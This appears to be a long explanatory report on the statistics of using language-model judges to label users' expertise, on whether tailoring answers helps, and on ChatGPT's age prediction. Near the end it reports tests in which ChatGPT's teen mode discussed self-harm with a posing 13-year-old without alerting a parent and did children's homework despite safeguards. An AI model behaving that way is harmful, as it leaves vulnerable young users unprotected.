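The pooled correction divides the false gap by a Youden's J of 0.535, which nearly doubles it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data when judges graded two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, J was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. A correction that used the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the less accurate model was better. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each group before trusting a corrected comparison.

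Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, show that when the judge's label is the outcome in a linear regression, the bias in each coefficient equals the coefficient from regressing the judge's errors on the same variables. In the example, the judge overstates expertise by an average of 6 points for native writers and understates it by an average of 2.3 points for non-native writers. The difference between these errors, 8.3 points, equals the false gap.

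Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, tested how much such errors matter, using 10,000 simulated patients, half of whom received a new drug. The true effect of the drug on the log-odds of an adverse event was 1.0. They compared three imaginary labelers:

| Labeler's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses events mostly among treated patients | 93.6% | 0.37 |
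| Misses events mostly among untreated patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate labeler produced the estimate closest to the true effect. Random errors shrank the estimated effect toward zero, while errors related to the treatment could bias it in either direction.

Such errors are common in practice. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023) found strong evidence that, for many of the labels it tested, models' mistakes in labeling interviews were related to characteristics of the people interviewed. When a model labels user expertise, the user's fluency in English, the length of their messages and the subject of the conversation could all affect the label, regardless of what the user knows.

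### How often the labels change the conclusion

The largest study of this problem is *Large Language Model Hacking* by Baumann and colleagues. They use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion, intentionally or not, because of the choice of model, prompt or settings. They collected 37 labeling tasks from published social science, including stance, ideology and humor, and had 18 models produce 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

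For each hypothesis, they ran one regression on the human labels and another on the model's labels. They counted the model's conclusion as wrong in three cases:

- The model's labels showed a statistically significant difference, but the human labels did not (a false positive).
- The human labels showed a significant difference, but the model's labels did not (a miss).
- Both showed a significant difference, but in opposite directions (a reversal).

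The overall risk is the average of the model's error rate when the human labels showed no difference and its error rate when they did. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

| Source of the labels | False positives | Misses | Reversals | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 31.7 | 4.3 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 32.4 | 5.0 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3 | 37.0 | 6.9 | 36.6 |
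| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8 | 59.1 | 15.7 | 50.3 |
| Random labels | 8.0 | 93.0 | 4.3 | 52.6 |

The false-positive column is the most informative. Random labels rarely produced a false difference between the groups because their errors were unrelated to group membership. GPT-4o's labels did so about three times as often, which suggests that its errors frequently differed between the groups.

High accuracy helped but did not ensure correct conclusions. On one task, some labels with an F1 score of 93% led to the wrong conclusion half of the time. On another, labels with an F1 score of 96% did so 16% of the time. This can happen because in large samples even a small false difference is statistically significant. If a judge labels about 16% of users as experts and each group has 10,000 users, a difference of just over one percentage point is enough.

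Baumann and colleagues' definition of a wrong conclusion includes a result that moves from p = 0.04 with human labels to p = 0.06 with the model's, although the two estimates may be almost identical. They found the highest error rates near the p = 0.05 threshold, but the rates stayed substantial far from it. Allowing for uncertainty in the human results changed the estimated risk little. Even when GPT-4o correctly detected a difference, it misestimated the size by an average of 41%. All of the models tested are now old, and current ones probably make fewer labeling errors. But a better model reliably lowers the risk only if its remaining errors are unrelated to the groups being compared.

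More recent models still produce conflicting results. Yang and Wang reanalyzed a trial of a reading program in 30 American elementary schools, replacing human graders' scores for the children's essays with scores from eight language models. The estimated effect was 0.44 with the human scores and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 with the models' scores. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the estimate closest to 0.44.

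### The link between expertise and satisfaction in Copilot

The main finding of the Copilot study depends on two sets of machine labels. Palta and colleagues compared the gap between the user's and the assistant's expertise with a score for the user's satisfaction. Satisfaction fell as the user's level rose above the assistant's, and the average score was negative once the user was one level higher. The gap accounted for 11% of the variation in satisfaction (R² = 0.11). Satisfaction also fell when the assistant pitched its answer below the user's level, but R² was only 0.03.

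The satisfaction score uses a method from *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024), in which a language model derives scoring rules from labeled examples and applies them to what users write. Palta and colleagues subtracted a dissatisfaction score from a satisfaction score to get a result between −100 and 100. They used GPT-4 for both these scores and the expertise labels to keep the model consistent, so the scores and labels can share errors.

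A few shared errors are enough to create a link between two labels. Suppose that the assistant answers below the user's level in 100 of 1,000 conversations, and that 20% of users are dissatisfied regardless of the level. In 50 other conversations, a satisfied user writes in a curt, technical style, and the judge wrongly labels the answer as below the user's level and the user as dissatisfied.

| | True labels | Judge's labels |
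|---|---|---|
| Answered below the user's level | 100 | 150 |
| Dissatisfied users among them | 20 (20%) | 70 (47%) |
| All other conversations | 900 | 850 |
| Dissatisfied users among them | 180 (20%) | 180 (21%) |

Each set of labels is 95% accurate, yet together they suggest that answering below the user's level more than doubles dissatisfaction.

Shared errors can also hide a real link. Suppose that 40 of the 100 users who received too simple an answer were dissatisfied, twice the normal rate. If 25 of those 40 wrote politely and in plain words, the judge might label them as satisfied novices and no longer count their answers as too simple. That would leave 15 dissatisfied users out of 75, or 20%, nearly the same as the measured rate of about 19% among everyone else.

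The expertise gap could also predict dissatisfaction without any labeling errors, because a wrong answer could cause both. The judge could reasonably rate an assistant that answered incorrectly as having low expertise. The user would be dissatisfied, and might look knowledgeable by pointing out the mistake. The results by subject are compatible with this explanation. Chatbots of that period often made mistakes in mathematics, and conversations about mathematics and logic had an average satisfaction score of −11, while the average in every other domain was positive.

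Palta and colleagues also found that the link was stronger for complex tasks (r = −0.29) than for simple ones (r = −0.04). This makes sense if the level of an answer matters more on harder tasks. But GPT-4 also labeled the complexity, and simple tasks may give it too little text to detect differences in expertise or satisfaction.

The researchers say that all their results are correlational and call for experiments that vary the assistant's level. Replacing the satisfaction score with users' own ratings would remove the dependence on one model, even without an experiment. Using a different model for one of the labels would help less, because language models tend to make the same errors.

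The link may still be real, since experts plausibly dislike shallow answers. But the study's p-values are tiny only because it includes so many conversations. They do not account for errors in the labels, so they are not evidence against these alternative explanations.

### Combining machine labels with a human-labeled sample

A researcher who has true labels for a small sample could ignore the judge and analyze only those. This gives an unbiased but imprecise answer. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, uses the sample to correct the judge's total instead. For a share or an average, it works as follows:

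1. Finish the codebook and the prompt, using texts that will play no part in the analysis.
2. Run the judge on the whole collection.
3. Draw a random sample from the collection and obtain true labels for it.
4. In the sample, subtract the judge's label from the true label for each text and average the differences.
5. Add this average to the judge's result for the whole collection.

If Y is the true label (1 for an expert, 0 for anyone else) and Ŷ the judge's label, the estimate is

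θ = average of Ŷ over the collection + average of (Y − Ŷ) over the sample

In the first example, the judge labels 16% of the users in the collection as experts. Suppose that in a random sample of 200 users it labels 32 as experts, but only 20 are. The average difference is (20 − 32) / 200 = −6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 10%.

The correction is valid however bad the judge is, because the sample measures its average error directly. A bad judge only makes the estimate less precise. In fact, plain prediction-powered inference can be less precise than the human labels alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues' *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the machine labels a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

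θ = average of Y over the sample + λ × (average of Ŷ over the collection − average of Ŷ over the sample)

A weight of 1 gives essentially the plain method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's labels. The researcher chooses the weight that gives the narrowest margin of error. The next table compares the methods for the same judge, assuming 200 human labels and a collection so large that its sampling error is negligible.

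| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 16% | close to 0 |
| Rogan–Gladen formula, error rates from the sample | 10% | ±7.4 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 10% | ±4.7 |
| Human labels only | 10% | ±4.2 |
| Weighted version, λ = 0.40 | 10% | ±3.6 |

The uncorrected figure is the only wrong one, although it looks by far the most precise. The Rogan–Gladen formula does badly because it uses the sample only to estimate the error rates, not to estimate the share of experts directly. It is more useful when the error rates come from a separate study that deliberately included many experts.

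The weighted version improves only modestly on the human labels alone, because this judge is mediocre. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between its labels and the true ones, which is 0.24 here. To get the margin down to two points, the researcher would need about 660 human labels with the judge and 860 without it.

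Ludwig and colleagues describe a version for comparing groups that uses two regressions. The researcher regresses the judge's labels on the variables of interest, regresses the judge's errors in the human-labeled sample on the same variables, and subtracts the second set of coefficients from the first. On average, this would remove the false 8-point gap between the native and non-native writers. But even with 200 human labels per group and the weighted method, the margin of error for the gap would be about five points, so the researcher could miss a real difference of a few points.

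They tested the correction on descriptions of bills in the US Congress, whose policy topics trained readers had already labeled. For each combination of topic, variable, model and prompt, they simulated 1,000 studies. Each study drew 5,000 bills and used the human labels for only 250 of them. Estimates from the uncorrected labels were often badly biased. The corrected estimates were reliably unbiased, and their confidence intervals contained the right answer about as often as they should. Results were similar with only 125 human labels. The corrected estimates also had a smaller average error than estimates from the human labels alone.

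Baumann and colleagues got less favorable results from two related corrections, which reduced false positives but missed many more real differences. The miss rate was up to 60 percentage points higher than when researchers simply mixed human and machine labels. Using 1,000 human labels and no machine labels gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%. The two studies measured success differently, one by the size of the error and the other by whether a result was significant. Label quality probably matters too. Bill topics are fairly clear, whereas the models did poorly on several of the 37 tasks, and the table above shows how little a mediocre judge adds.

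*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. The first is that the human-labeled sample comes from the same population as the rest of the collection. This would fail if the human labels came from a voluntary survey that experts were more likely to answer. The labels would then be biased themselves, and no correction based on them could fix the estimate.

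The second assumption is that the researcher has not used the same true labels to build the judge. Otherwise the correction will be too small and the margin of error too narrow. The third is that the judge's inputs and the other variables in the analysis are available for every text. Halterman and Keith's simulation showed that no correction of this kind can make up for an incomplete codebook.

Design-based supervised learning, from *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), relaxes the first assumption. The sample need not represent every kind of text equally, as long as the researcher knows each text's probability of selection and none is zero. The method replaces the label of each human-labeled text with

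Ŷ + (Y − Ŷ) / probability of selection

and keeps the judge's label for the rest. If the researcher checks one in ten of the users labeled Novice, each error found there counts ten times. This allows heavier sampling of rare labels such as Expert without biasing the result.

### What to fix in advance and what to report

Researchers who can choose the model and prompt can easily find a desired result, deliberately or not. Baumann and colleagues found at least one combination of model and prompt that produced a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference. When they used only the seven best models, they could still do this for 70%.

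Before looking at the results, a researcher should write down the hypothesis and statistical test, the model version, the prompt, the settings and any cutoff for turning scores into labels. A researcher who plans to choose among several prompts should also write down the rule for choosing, such as accuracy on a separate set of human-labeled texts. The researcher should also decide how many true labels to collect, how to sample them and which groups to compare, because estimating each group's error rates requires enough true labels from that group.

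The report should give the uncorrected and corrected estimates side by side, with a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in the correction. It should state how many true labels there were and where they came from, and give the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each group. It should also include the results from every model and prompt tried, which matters most when there are no true labels. Ludwig and colleagues used five OpenAI models and nine prompts to label financial headlines as good or bad news for a company, and compared the labels with later stock returns. The size and sometimes the direction of the estimated relationship depended on the model and prompt, and without true labels a reader could not tell which estimate to believe.

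## Deciding whether to adapt answers to the inferred level

A researcher who knows a judge's error rates can correct a total but can't tell from them which users the judge mislabeled. A developer who wants to tailor answers therefore has to decide whether acting on an uncertain label is better than ignoring it. Answers can still differ between users if the developer ignores the label, because language models adjust to whoever seems to be writing without being told to.

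### Adaptation without a label

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* looks for this adjustment inside Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. Each of the model's 28 layers turns the text into a list of numbers, called activations. The researcher took 600 conversations that GPT-3.5 had written in the voice of a child, an adolescent, an adult or an older adult, and added "I think the age of this user is" to the end of each. The researcher then trained a classifier for each layer to tell the four groups apart, using a linear probe, which classifies text from a weighted sum of the activations. Some probes reached 95% accuracy.

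A second experiment used 96 conversations written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which someone from one age group sends the first two messages and someone from another group sends the next three. In half of them, the first user announces the change. In one, a child says that it is bedtime and his mother is taking over. The probe detected announced changes almost immediately. Unannounced changes took it up to two turns on average, depending on the new user's age group. It always identified adolescents at once, but this may only be because it tended to output that label when the evidence was mixed. For example, after one unannounced change from a child to an adult, it output "adolescent" for a while.

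The task is easy in these conversations because the children talk about dinosaurs and teddy bears and the adults ask for memos about project deadlines, so the probe may be detecting the topic more than the person. The researcher did find that age-related nouns drove the probe's output. The age estimate had only a modest effect on the model's answers. When the researcher pushed the activations toward "child" and asked for money tips, the model still recommended paying off high-interest debt.

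A developer cannot reliably learn how a model is adapting by asking it. When the researcher asked Llama for the user's age group, it usually answered "child", although the probe could identify the correct group from its activations. Pushing the activations toward the correct group improved the answers. The researcher interprets this as unlocking knowledge the model already had, but the evidence is weak because the push itself supplied the correct group. Larger models are probably better at stating such estimates, but a judge's label may still differ from the estimate that shapes an answer, even when the same model produces both.

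Anthropic studied a sample of one million conversations from November 2025 between real users and Claude, a much larger model. It compared the years of schooling needed to understand users' prompts with the years needed to understand Claude's replies. The averages were strongly correlated, at 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 49 US states and Washington, D.C. Anthropic concludes that Claude can give sophisticated answers but tends to do so only when the prompt is sophisticated.

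Part of this correlation probably comes from what people ask about. Claude rated both prompts and replies at about 13.8 years of schooling for software development and just over 9 years for everyday personal tasks. A country where 80% of requests concern software and 20% concern personal tasks would average about 12.9 years for both prompts and replies, and a country with the opposite mix would average about 10, even if Claude answered every software question at the same level. The same model also rated both sides of each conversation, so a tendency to overrate technical vocabulary would raise both ratings. A better test of whether Claude adapts to the person would compare its replies to simple and sophisticated versions of the same question.

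If Claude matches its replies to the wording of the question, people who write plainly get plain answers regardless of what they know. In that case, answers given without an expertise label are already adapted to the user's wording, and a label is useful only if it improves on that adaptation.

### Effects on satisfaction

Park and colleagues first measured the benefit of tailoring with levels that users reported themselves, not levels inferred by ExPerT. For each query, the 40 students rated two answers from 1 to 5, an ordinary one and one written for the level they had reported. The ordinary answers averaged 3.71 and the tailored ones 4.36. The students had just stated their level, which may have made the tailored answer easy to recognize.

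Sixteen of the students later rated new GPT-5.3 answers to 522 of their earlier queries. For each query, they rated an ordinary answer, one for the level that ExPerT had inferred, and one for the level they had originally reported.

| Self-reported level | Queries | Ordinary answer | Inferred level | Reported level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 291 | 3.60 | 4.02 | 4.08 |
| Beginner | 72 | 3.49 | 3.96 | 4.15 |
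| Intermediate | 90 | 3.66 | 3.83 | 3.67 |
| Proficient | 44 | 3.57 | 3.91 | 3.89 |
| Expert | 25 | 3.52 | 4.12 | 4.28 |
| All | 522 | 3.59 | 3.98 | 4.01 |

Both kinds of tailored answer scored significantly higher than the ordinary one and did not differ significantly from each other. Judging by the published test statistics, using the inferred level instead of the reported one probably lowered scores by less than about 0.1 points. This is good evidence that small labeling errors barely reduce satisfaction. But ExPerT was given ten of each student's earlier ratings, so the result does not apply to a judge that has only the query.

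The follow-up also lacked a condition in which every answer was written for novices. Novices and beginners wrote 70% of the queries and account for about 78% of the gain from using the inferred level. Most of these users might have been just as satisfied if the system had written every answer for a novice, without inferring anyone's level. Experts' ratings rose by 0.60 with the inferred level, which is a reason to doubt that novice answers would suit everyone, but their 25 queries are too few to settle the question. The study also didn't deliberately give experts answers written for novices, or the reverse, so it can't show how much harm a serious labeling error would do.

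### Correct answers, mental load and learning

Satisfied users don't necessarily make better decisions or learn more. In their Adobe study, Li and colleagues measured correct answers. Thirteen people used the assistant during two timed sets of exam questions. It tailored its answers for only one set, and a coin flip decided which version came first. Novices got step-by-step explanations with little jargon, experts got short technical answers, and intermediates got something in between. The levels came from job roles, not from a judge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on questions where people consulted the assistant.

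| | Novices | Intermediates | Experts | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 49.2 | 56.3 | 68.3 | 58.1 |
| Tailored assistant | 56.0 | 51.3 | 74.2 | 62.0 |

The overall gain of about four points could easily be due to chance. Each set had eight questions, so one more correct answer raised a person's score by at least 12.5 points and the four intermediates' average by at least three. The apparent harm to intermediates could therefore come from one or two answers.

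Participants also rated the demands of the task. With the tailored assistant, mental demand rose from 5.00 to 5.31 and frustration from 3.69 to 3.84, while time pressure and effort fell slightly. People found the tailored answers a little more helpful but a little harder to understand. These differences are also small for a sample of 13 people. Li and colleagues suggest that the longer explanations for novices and the delays from extra model calls burdened participants, who had only ten minutes.

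Four of the novices later compared pairs of answers without a time limit. They preferred the tailored answer in 11 or 12 of 14 comparisons, depending on whether they were judging helpfulness, relevance, clarity or fit with their expertise. Li and colleagues had chosen queries on which the assistant had been useful, so the sample doesn't obviously favor either version, but it leaves out the hard cases. If the pattern is real, the best answer depends on how much time a person has as well as on what they know. A model could correctly label a user as a novice and still trigger an explanation that is too long for the time they have.

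The participants also reported how they arrived at each answer. With tailoring, the share who said the assistant gave them the answer directly fell from 47.3% to 23.1%, while the share who worked it out from the response rose from 18.2% to 34.6%. Guessing rose from 34.5% to 42.3%. Li and colleagues suggest tailoring may encourage deeper thinking, but the tailored answers may also have stated the solution less clearly. More thinking would be welcome in a course, but not when someone needs the right setting within a minute.

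Neither study can show whether tailoring helps people learn. The Adobe participants had the assistant open during the exam, so their scores are weak evidence of what they would remember. Park and colleagues gave the students a quiz after each subject, but every student had seen both versions of the answers, so the quiz could not separate the effects of the two versions. A better experiment would randomly assign people to tailored or ordinary answers and test them later without the chatbot.

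Such an experiment would need to include experts, because simpler teaching can hinder them. Educational psychologists such as Slava Kalyuga describe an expertise reversal effect, in which detailed guidance that helps novices learn stops helping, or even hinders, people who already know the subject. If the same applies to chatbots, experts who receive an answer written for novices may learn less from it, as well as losing the time it takes to skim it.

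The chatbot also has to follow the tailoring instructions. While preparing their assistant, Li and colleagues asked for changes in readability, jargon and length, and checked whether the answers changed as requested. Their original prompt produced the intended readability only 53.1% of the time. The best of 15 new prompts raised this to 75.8%, but both figures count cases where the user had no preference as successes. A developer should therefore check that answers for novices and experts differ before asking whether users prefer them.

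### Asking before answering

Cao and Huang built a system called PASSING that questions users about their understanding before it answers. It works in five steps:

1. It drafts an answer and maps the concepts that a reader would need to understand it.
2. It chooses what to ask about from 13 strategies, such as the difference between two similar concepts or the use of an idea in a new situation.
3. It chooses how to ask from eight strategies, such as acknowledging that the topic is difficult and then asking about one small part.
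4. It uses the reply to fill in a form with the five aspects of the Dreyfus model, including what the user knows and how they make decisions.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the form is complete or it reaches a limit on questions, then estimates the level and writes the final answer.

Cao and Huang developed the strategies by having the system question simulated users, some of whom refused to answer questions that were too demanding or badly phrased. A language model then analyzed which questions revealed the most about a user's level and turned them into general rules.

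In one example, a user asks why large-aperture telescopes can detect fainter objects. PASSING's first question is how light-gathering power differs from magnification, and the user says they thought a bigger aperture was mainly for zooming in. The next question is how to collect more rainwater. The user guesses that a wider opening would catch more, and that a bigger telescope might catch more light in the same way. PASSING labels the user an advanced beginner and explains that doubling the aperture's diameter roughly quadruples the light collected.

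The user learns most of the answer from the second question, so the exchange has some value beyond labeling the user. But the final explanation is only a few sentences long, and most people could have followed it without answering two questions first. Questions like these make more sense before a longer explanation.

In the main human test, ten graduate students in computer science and AI each held 50 conversations, ten at each of the five levels. The table shows how often the system identified the level a student was playing. The middle column gives the results when the model simply read the query.

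| Model and question collection | Query alone | After PASSING's questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 16.0% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o, ARC-MCAS | 20.0% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MMLU-Pro | 20.0% | 67.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ARC-MCAS | 22.0% | 56.0% |

Accuracy from the query alone was close to the 20% expected from guessing among five levels. The design of the test almost guaranteed this, because the queries were exam questions and the levels were roles assigned for the test. The benefit of asking would probably be smaller with real queries.

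The students also worked from descriptions of the same five aspects that PASSING is meant to fill in, so their replies were likely to contain relevant clues. Someone with patchy knowledge or little patience for a quiz would be harder to assess.

In a separate test with simulated users, GPT-4o had the most trouble identifying experts. It identified 32 of 33 novices but only 12 of 33 experts, and it usually rated the other experts one or two levels too low. One question may be enough to confirm that someone doesn't know a basic concept, but a brief exchange doesn't provide enough evidence to tell an expert from a proficient user.

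More accurate labels did not necessarily make answers much easier to understand. In the simulations, questioning raised GPT-4o's labeling accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 16% to 77.1%, but the comprehensibility of its answers rose only from 3.69 to 3.83 on a five-point scale. The human role-players reported a much larger difference, rating PASSING 4.62 and a system that inferred their level from earlier conversations 3.41. However, they could tell which system had questioned them, and they were judging whether an answer would be clear to the person they were pretending to be.

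### When to simplify and when to ask

A developer can combine the chance that a user is a novice with the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that a too-simple answer costs an expert 1 unit and a too-technical answer costs a novice 3, because the expert can skim but the novice may be unable to use the answer at all. If p is the chance that the user is a novice, the expected costs are

simple answer: (1 − p) × 1

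technical answer: p × 3

The simple answer is better when 1 − p is less than 3p, or when p exceeds 25%. More generally, the threshold is the harm of giving an expert the simple answer divided by the combined harm of both mistakes. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%.

Asking a question that settles the user's level removes the remaining expected harm from answering at the wrong level. The question is worth asking if it burdens the user less than that harm would. The burden includes the delay, the effort of replying and the risk that the user gives up.

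| Chance of a novice | Cost of simple answer | Cost of technical answer | Better choice | Most that a perfect question is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.15 | Technical | 0.15 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | Either | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 1.20 | Simple | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 2.70 | Simple | 0.10 |

If there is a 40% chance that the user is a novice, the developer should simplify the answer when asking a question isn't possible. When it is possible, the developer should ask if a perfect question adds a loss of less than 0.6. Asking is most valuable at the 25% threshold, where the developer has no reason to prefer either answer. It is rarely worthwhile for users who are almost certainly novices.

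Real questions are less reliable. Suppose that a question correctly identifies 80% of novices and 80% of experts, and that the developer then acts on the result. At a 40% chance of a novice, the expected cost of the remaining mistakes is

0.60 × 0.20 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.20 × 3 = 0.36

Asking the question now saves only 0.24, so it is worthwhile only if the burden of asking is smaller than that. If the user's reply were right two-thirds of the time or less, asking would save nothing, because the simple answer would be at least as good whatever the user said.

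The same reasoning shows whether a judge's label is useful. In the invented confusion matrix from the section on accuracy, the judge labeled 74% of 200 users correctly. If we leave out the intermediate users, assuming either answer suits them, novices make up 94% of those labeled Novice, 67% of those labeled Intermediate and 25% of those labeled Expert. None of these is below the 25% threshold, so a developer using this judge could do no better than give everyone the simple answer, which requires no judge. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the Expert label would justify a technical answer, making the judge useful.

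These percentages should come from a sample with true labels, because a judge that reports 90% confidence may be wrong far more than 10% of the time. Comparing p with the threshold is useful only if p is accurate. The harm from an answer at the wrong level is even harder to estimate, because the studies of tailoring did not deliberately give people such answers. A developer could run that experiment with ordinary users, measuring how often they abandon the conversation, ask for clarification or fail at the task. Where a misunderstanding could cause serious harm, as with medication doses, even a small chance that the user is a novice would justify the simpler answer.

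### Settings and layered answers

Users can also set the level themselves. Li and colleagues recommend this in addition to automatic tailoring, for example through a control for response length. Users know how much time they have and what they want the answer for, neither of which a judge can easily infer. A setting also avoids mistaking novices for experts when they paste in someone else's question.

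A single permanent setting would not suit expertise, which varies by subject, and many users would leave it at its default. A button under each answer for a simpler or more technical version would let users choose when it matters, though they would first have to read part of an unsuitable answer. The clicks would give the developer some evidence of which answers were too simple or too technical, but some users would put up with an unsuitable answer without clicking.

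Another option is to give everyone the same layered answer, with a brief direct response first, followed by definitions, steps and examples that experts can skip. This needs no label, but it makes answers longer, which may have been part of the problem for hurried novices at Adobe. Hiding the explanation behind a click would shorten the answer, but the opening would have to be clear enough for novices to know what to open.

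To include a layered answer in the decision rule, suppose that the extra reading adds a loss of 0.3 for every user. The layered answer is then better than both the simple and the technical one whenever the chance of a novice is between 10% and 70%. At 40%, it is also better than asking the question with 80% reliability, even if asking adds no loss of its own, because 0.3 is less than the expected loss of 0.36 that remains after the question. A layered answer is therefore a sensible default for a new user, with tailoring reserved for cases where the evidence is strong.

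Inferring a user's level silently requires the least effort from them but gives them no chance to correct a mistake. An expert who keeps receiving elementary answers may conclude that the chatbot is shallow and never learn that it has labeled them a novice. A developer can keep most of the convenience by showing the inferred level beside the answer and letting the user change it. The system should also reconsider the level during the conversation, since a model instructed to address a novice may continue to do so after the user's messages show more expertise.

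### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI uses inferred age on a much larger scale to decide which ChatGPT accounts get protections for people under 18. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may consider the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and how long it has existed. *Our approach to age prediction* also lists the user's stated age. The system can override that age, so it may treat an adult who gave a correct date of birth as a teenager.

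OpenAI calls this an age prediction model and does not say how it works internally. The mix of account history and activity patterns suggests a conventional classifier trained on many accounts rather than a language model prompted to read someone's messages and name their age group. A prompted language model could still supply one of the inputs, such as the topics of conversation. Acting on an uncertain label poses the same problem in either case.

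OpenAI acknowledges that the prediction is "not perfect" but gives no error rates. If 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to teenagers, a system that identifies 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the adults would place 90 teenagers and 45 adults in the teen version. One in three accounts there would belong to an adult, and ten teenagers would keep the adult version. Without both error rates and the share of teenagers among users, nobody outside OpenAI can estimate how many accounts are misclassified.

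An account flagged as under 18 stays active but moves to a version called ChatGPT for Teens. This version has no ads and may limit some features and reduce content such as graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, material that promotes unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. OpenAI notifies users by email and in ChatGPT when the system moves them out of the adult version. Users can also see in their account settings whether ChatGPT treats them as under 18, which makes this label more visible than a silent expertise label would be.

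Adults can correct a wrong label through Persona, an outside company that verifies age. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both. OpenAI says Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age prediction. Once someone has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. People can also verify in advance to avoid the prediction, if their account has that option.

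OpenAI describes the selfie check as fast and simple. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* criticizes this description for leaving out plain terms such as "biometrics" and "facial recognition". An adult whom the system mislabels must either keep the restrictions or give a third party a photograph or an identity document. For some people, sharing these is a real drawback, and a count of successful appeals would leave out everyone who decided against it.

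The appeal process also finds only adults mistaken for teenagers, since they get a notice and have a reason to object. A teenager placed in the adult version gets no such notice and may prefer to stay there. OpenAI would therefore need a sample of accounts with independently verified ages to measure how many teenagers the system misses.

Correctly predicting that a user is a teenager protects them only if the resulting restrictions and warnings work. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children. The testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, some before and some after ChatGPT for Teens launched in August 2026. In one test, a person posing as a 13-year-old discussed self-harm for 15 minutes on an account linked to a parent, but ChatGPT didn't alert the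 parent. Conversations of up to an hour about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder also produced no alerts. Some other safeguards worked, but those meant to stop ChatGPT from doing children's homework did not.

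## Checking whether some groups get worse answers

Some groups of users can get worse answers for two reasons. The judge may mislabel one group more often than another, as in the earlier example of native and non-native writers of English. Or the label may be correct, but the model that writes the answers may still give one group worse ones. Each failure needs its own test, because a better judge would not fix an answering model that treats groups differently.

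### Counting the judge's errors by group

An auditor tests the judge by collecting true labels for users in each group and comparing users with the same true level. Comparing only how often each group is labeled Novice isn't enough, because the groups may really differ in expertise. For example, if 100 native and 100 non-native writers of English have all passed an expert-level test, the judge might label 20 of the native writers and 40 of the non-native writers as novices. That gap is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

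The harm depends on how much the answers differ between labels. Suppose the model correctly labels 80% of native-speaking experts and 60% of non-native ones. Suppose also that an answer written for experts contains the detail an expert needs 90% of the time, and one written for novices does so 60% of the time. The native speakers then get what they need in 84% of cases and the non-native speakers in 78%, so a 20-point gap in labels leads to a six-point gap in answers.

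*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) compared how 19 models rated texts in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. All 19 rated the dialect texts significantly lower for professional tone and for sounding like an educated speaker. Sixteen also rated the dialect's speakers as less intelligent, although the difference was significant for only 11. A model that infers expertise from how educated someone sounds would therefore underrate the expertise of people who write in this dialect.

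Averages can hide the problem. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a conventional emotion classifier called SpanEmo had a false-positive rate of 25% on texts with few features of the dialect and 60% on texts with many. Yet average recall across emotions hardly changed with dialect, and false positives for positive emotions were more common in texts with fewer dialect features.

The source of the true labels matters here too. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) cites research showing that native English speakers tend to see non-native speakers as less educated and less competent. If human readers with this bias supply the true labels, a judge with the same bias will appear equally accurate for native and non-native speakers. Labels from tests and self-reports avoid this particular problem.

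### How to run a counterfactual test

In a counterfactual test of the answering model, the auditor sends the same request twice, changing only the user's apparent trait, and compares the answers. If the system includes a judge, the auditor sets the judge's label by hand so that the judge cannot cause any difference.

The trait can appear in a stated biography, a name, a stored profile, the wording of the request, or a hint, such as a food or a hobby. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) generated sets of matched five-turn dialogues for 50 scenarios. The dialogues in a set share a topic, but only some contain one hint per user turn. The topic must stay fixed because a user who asks about a different subject should get a different answer.

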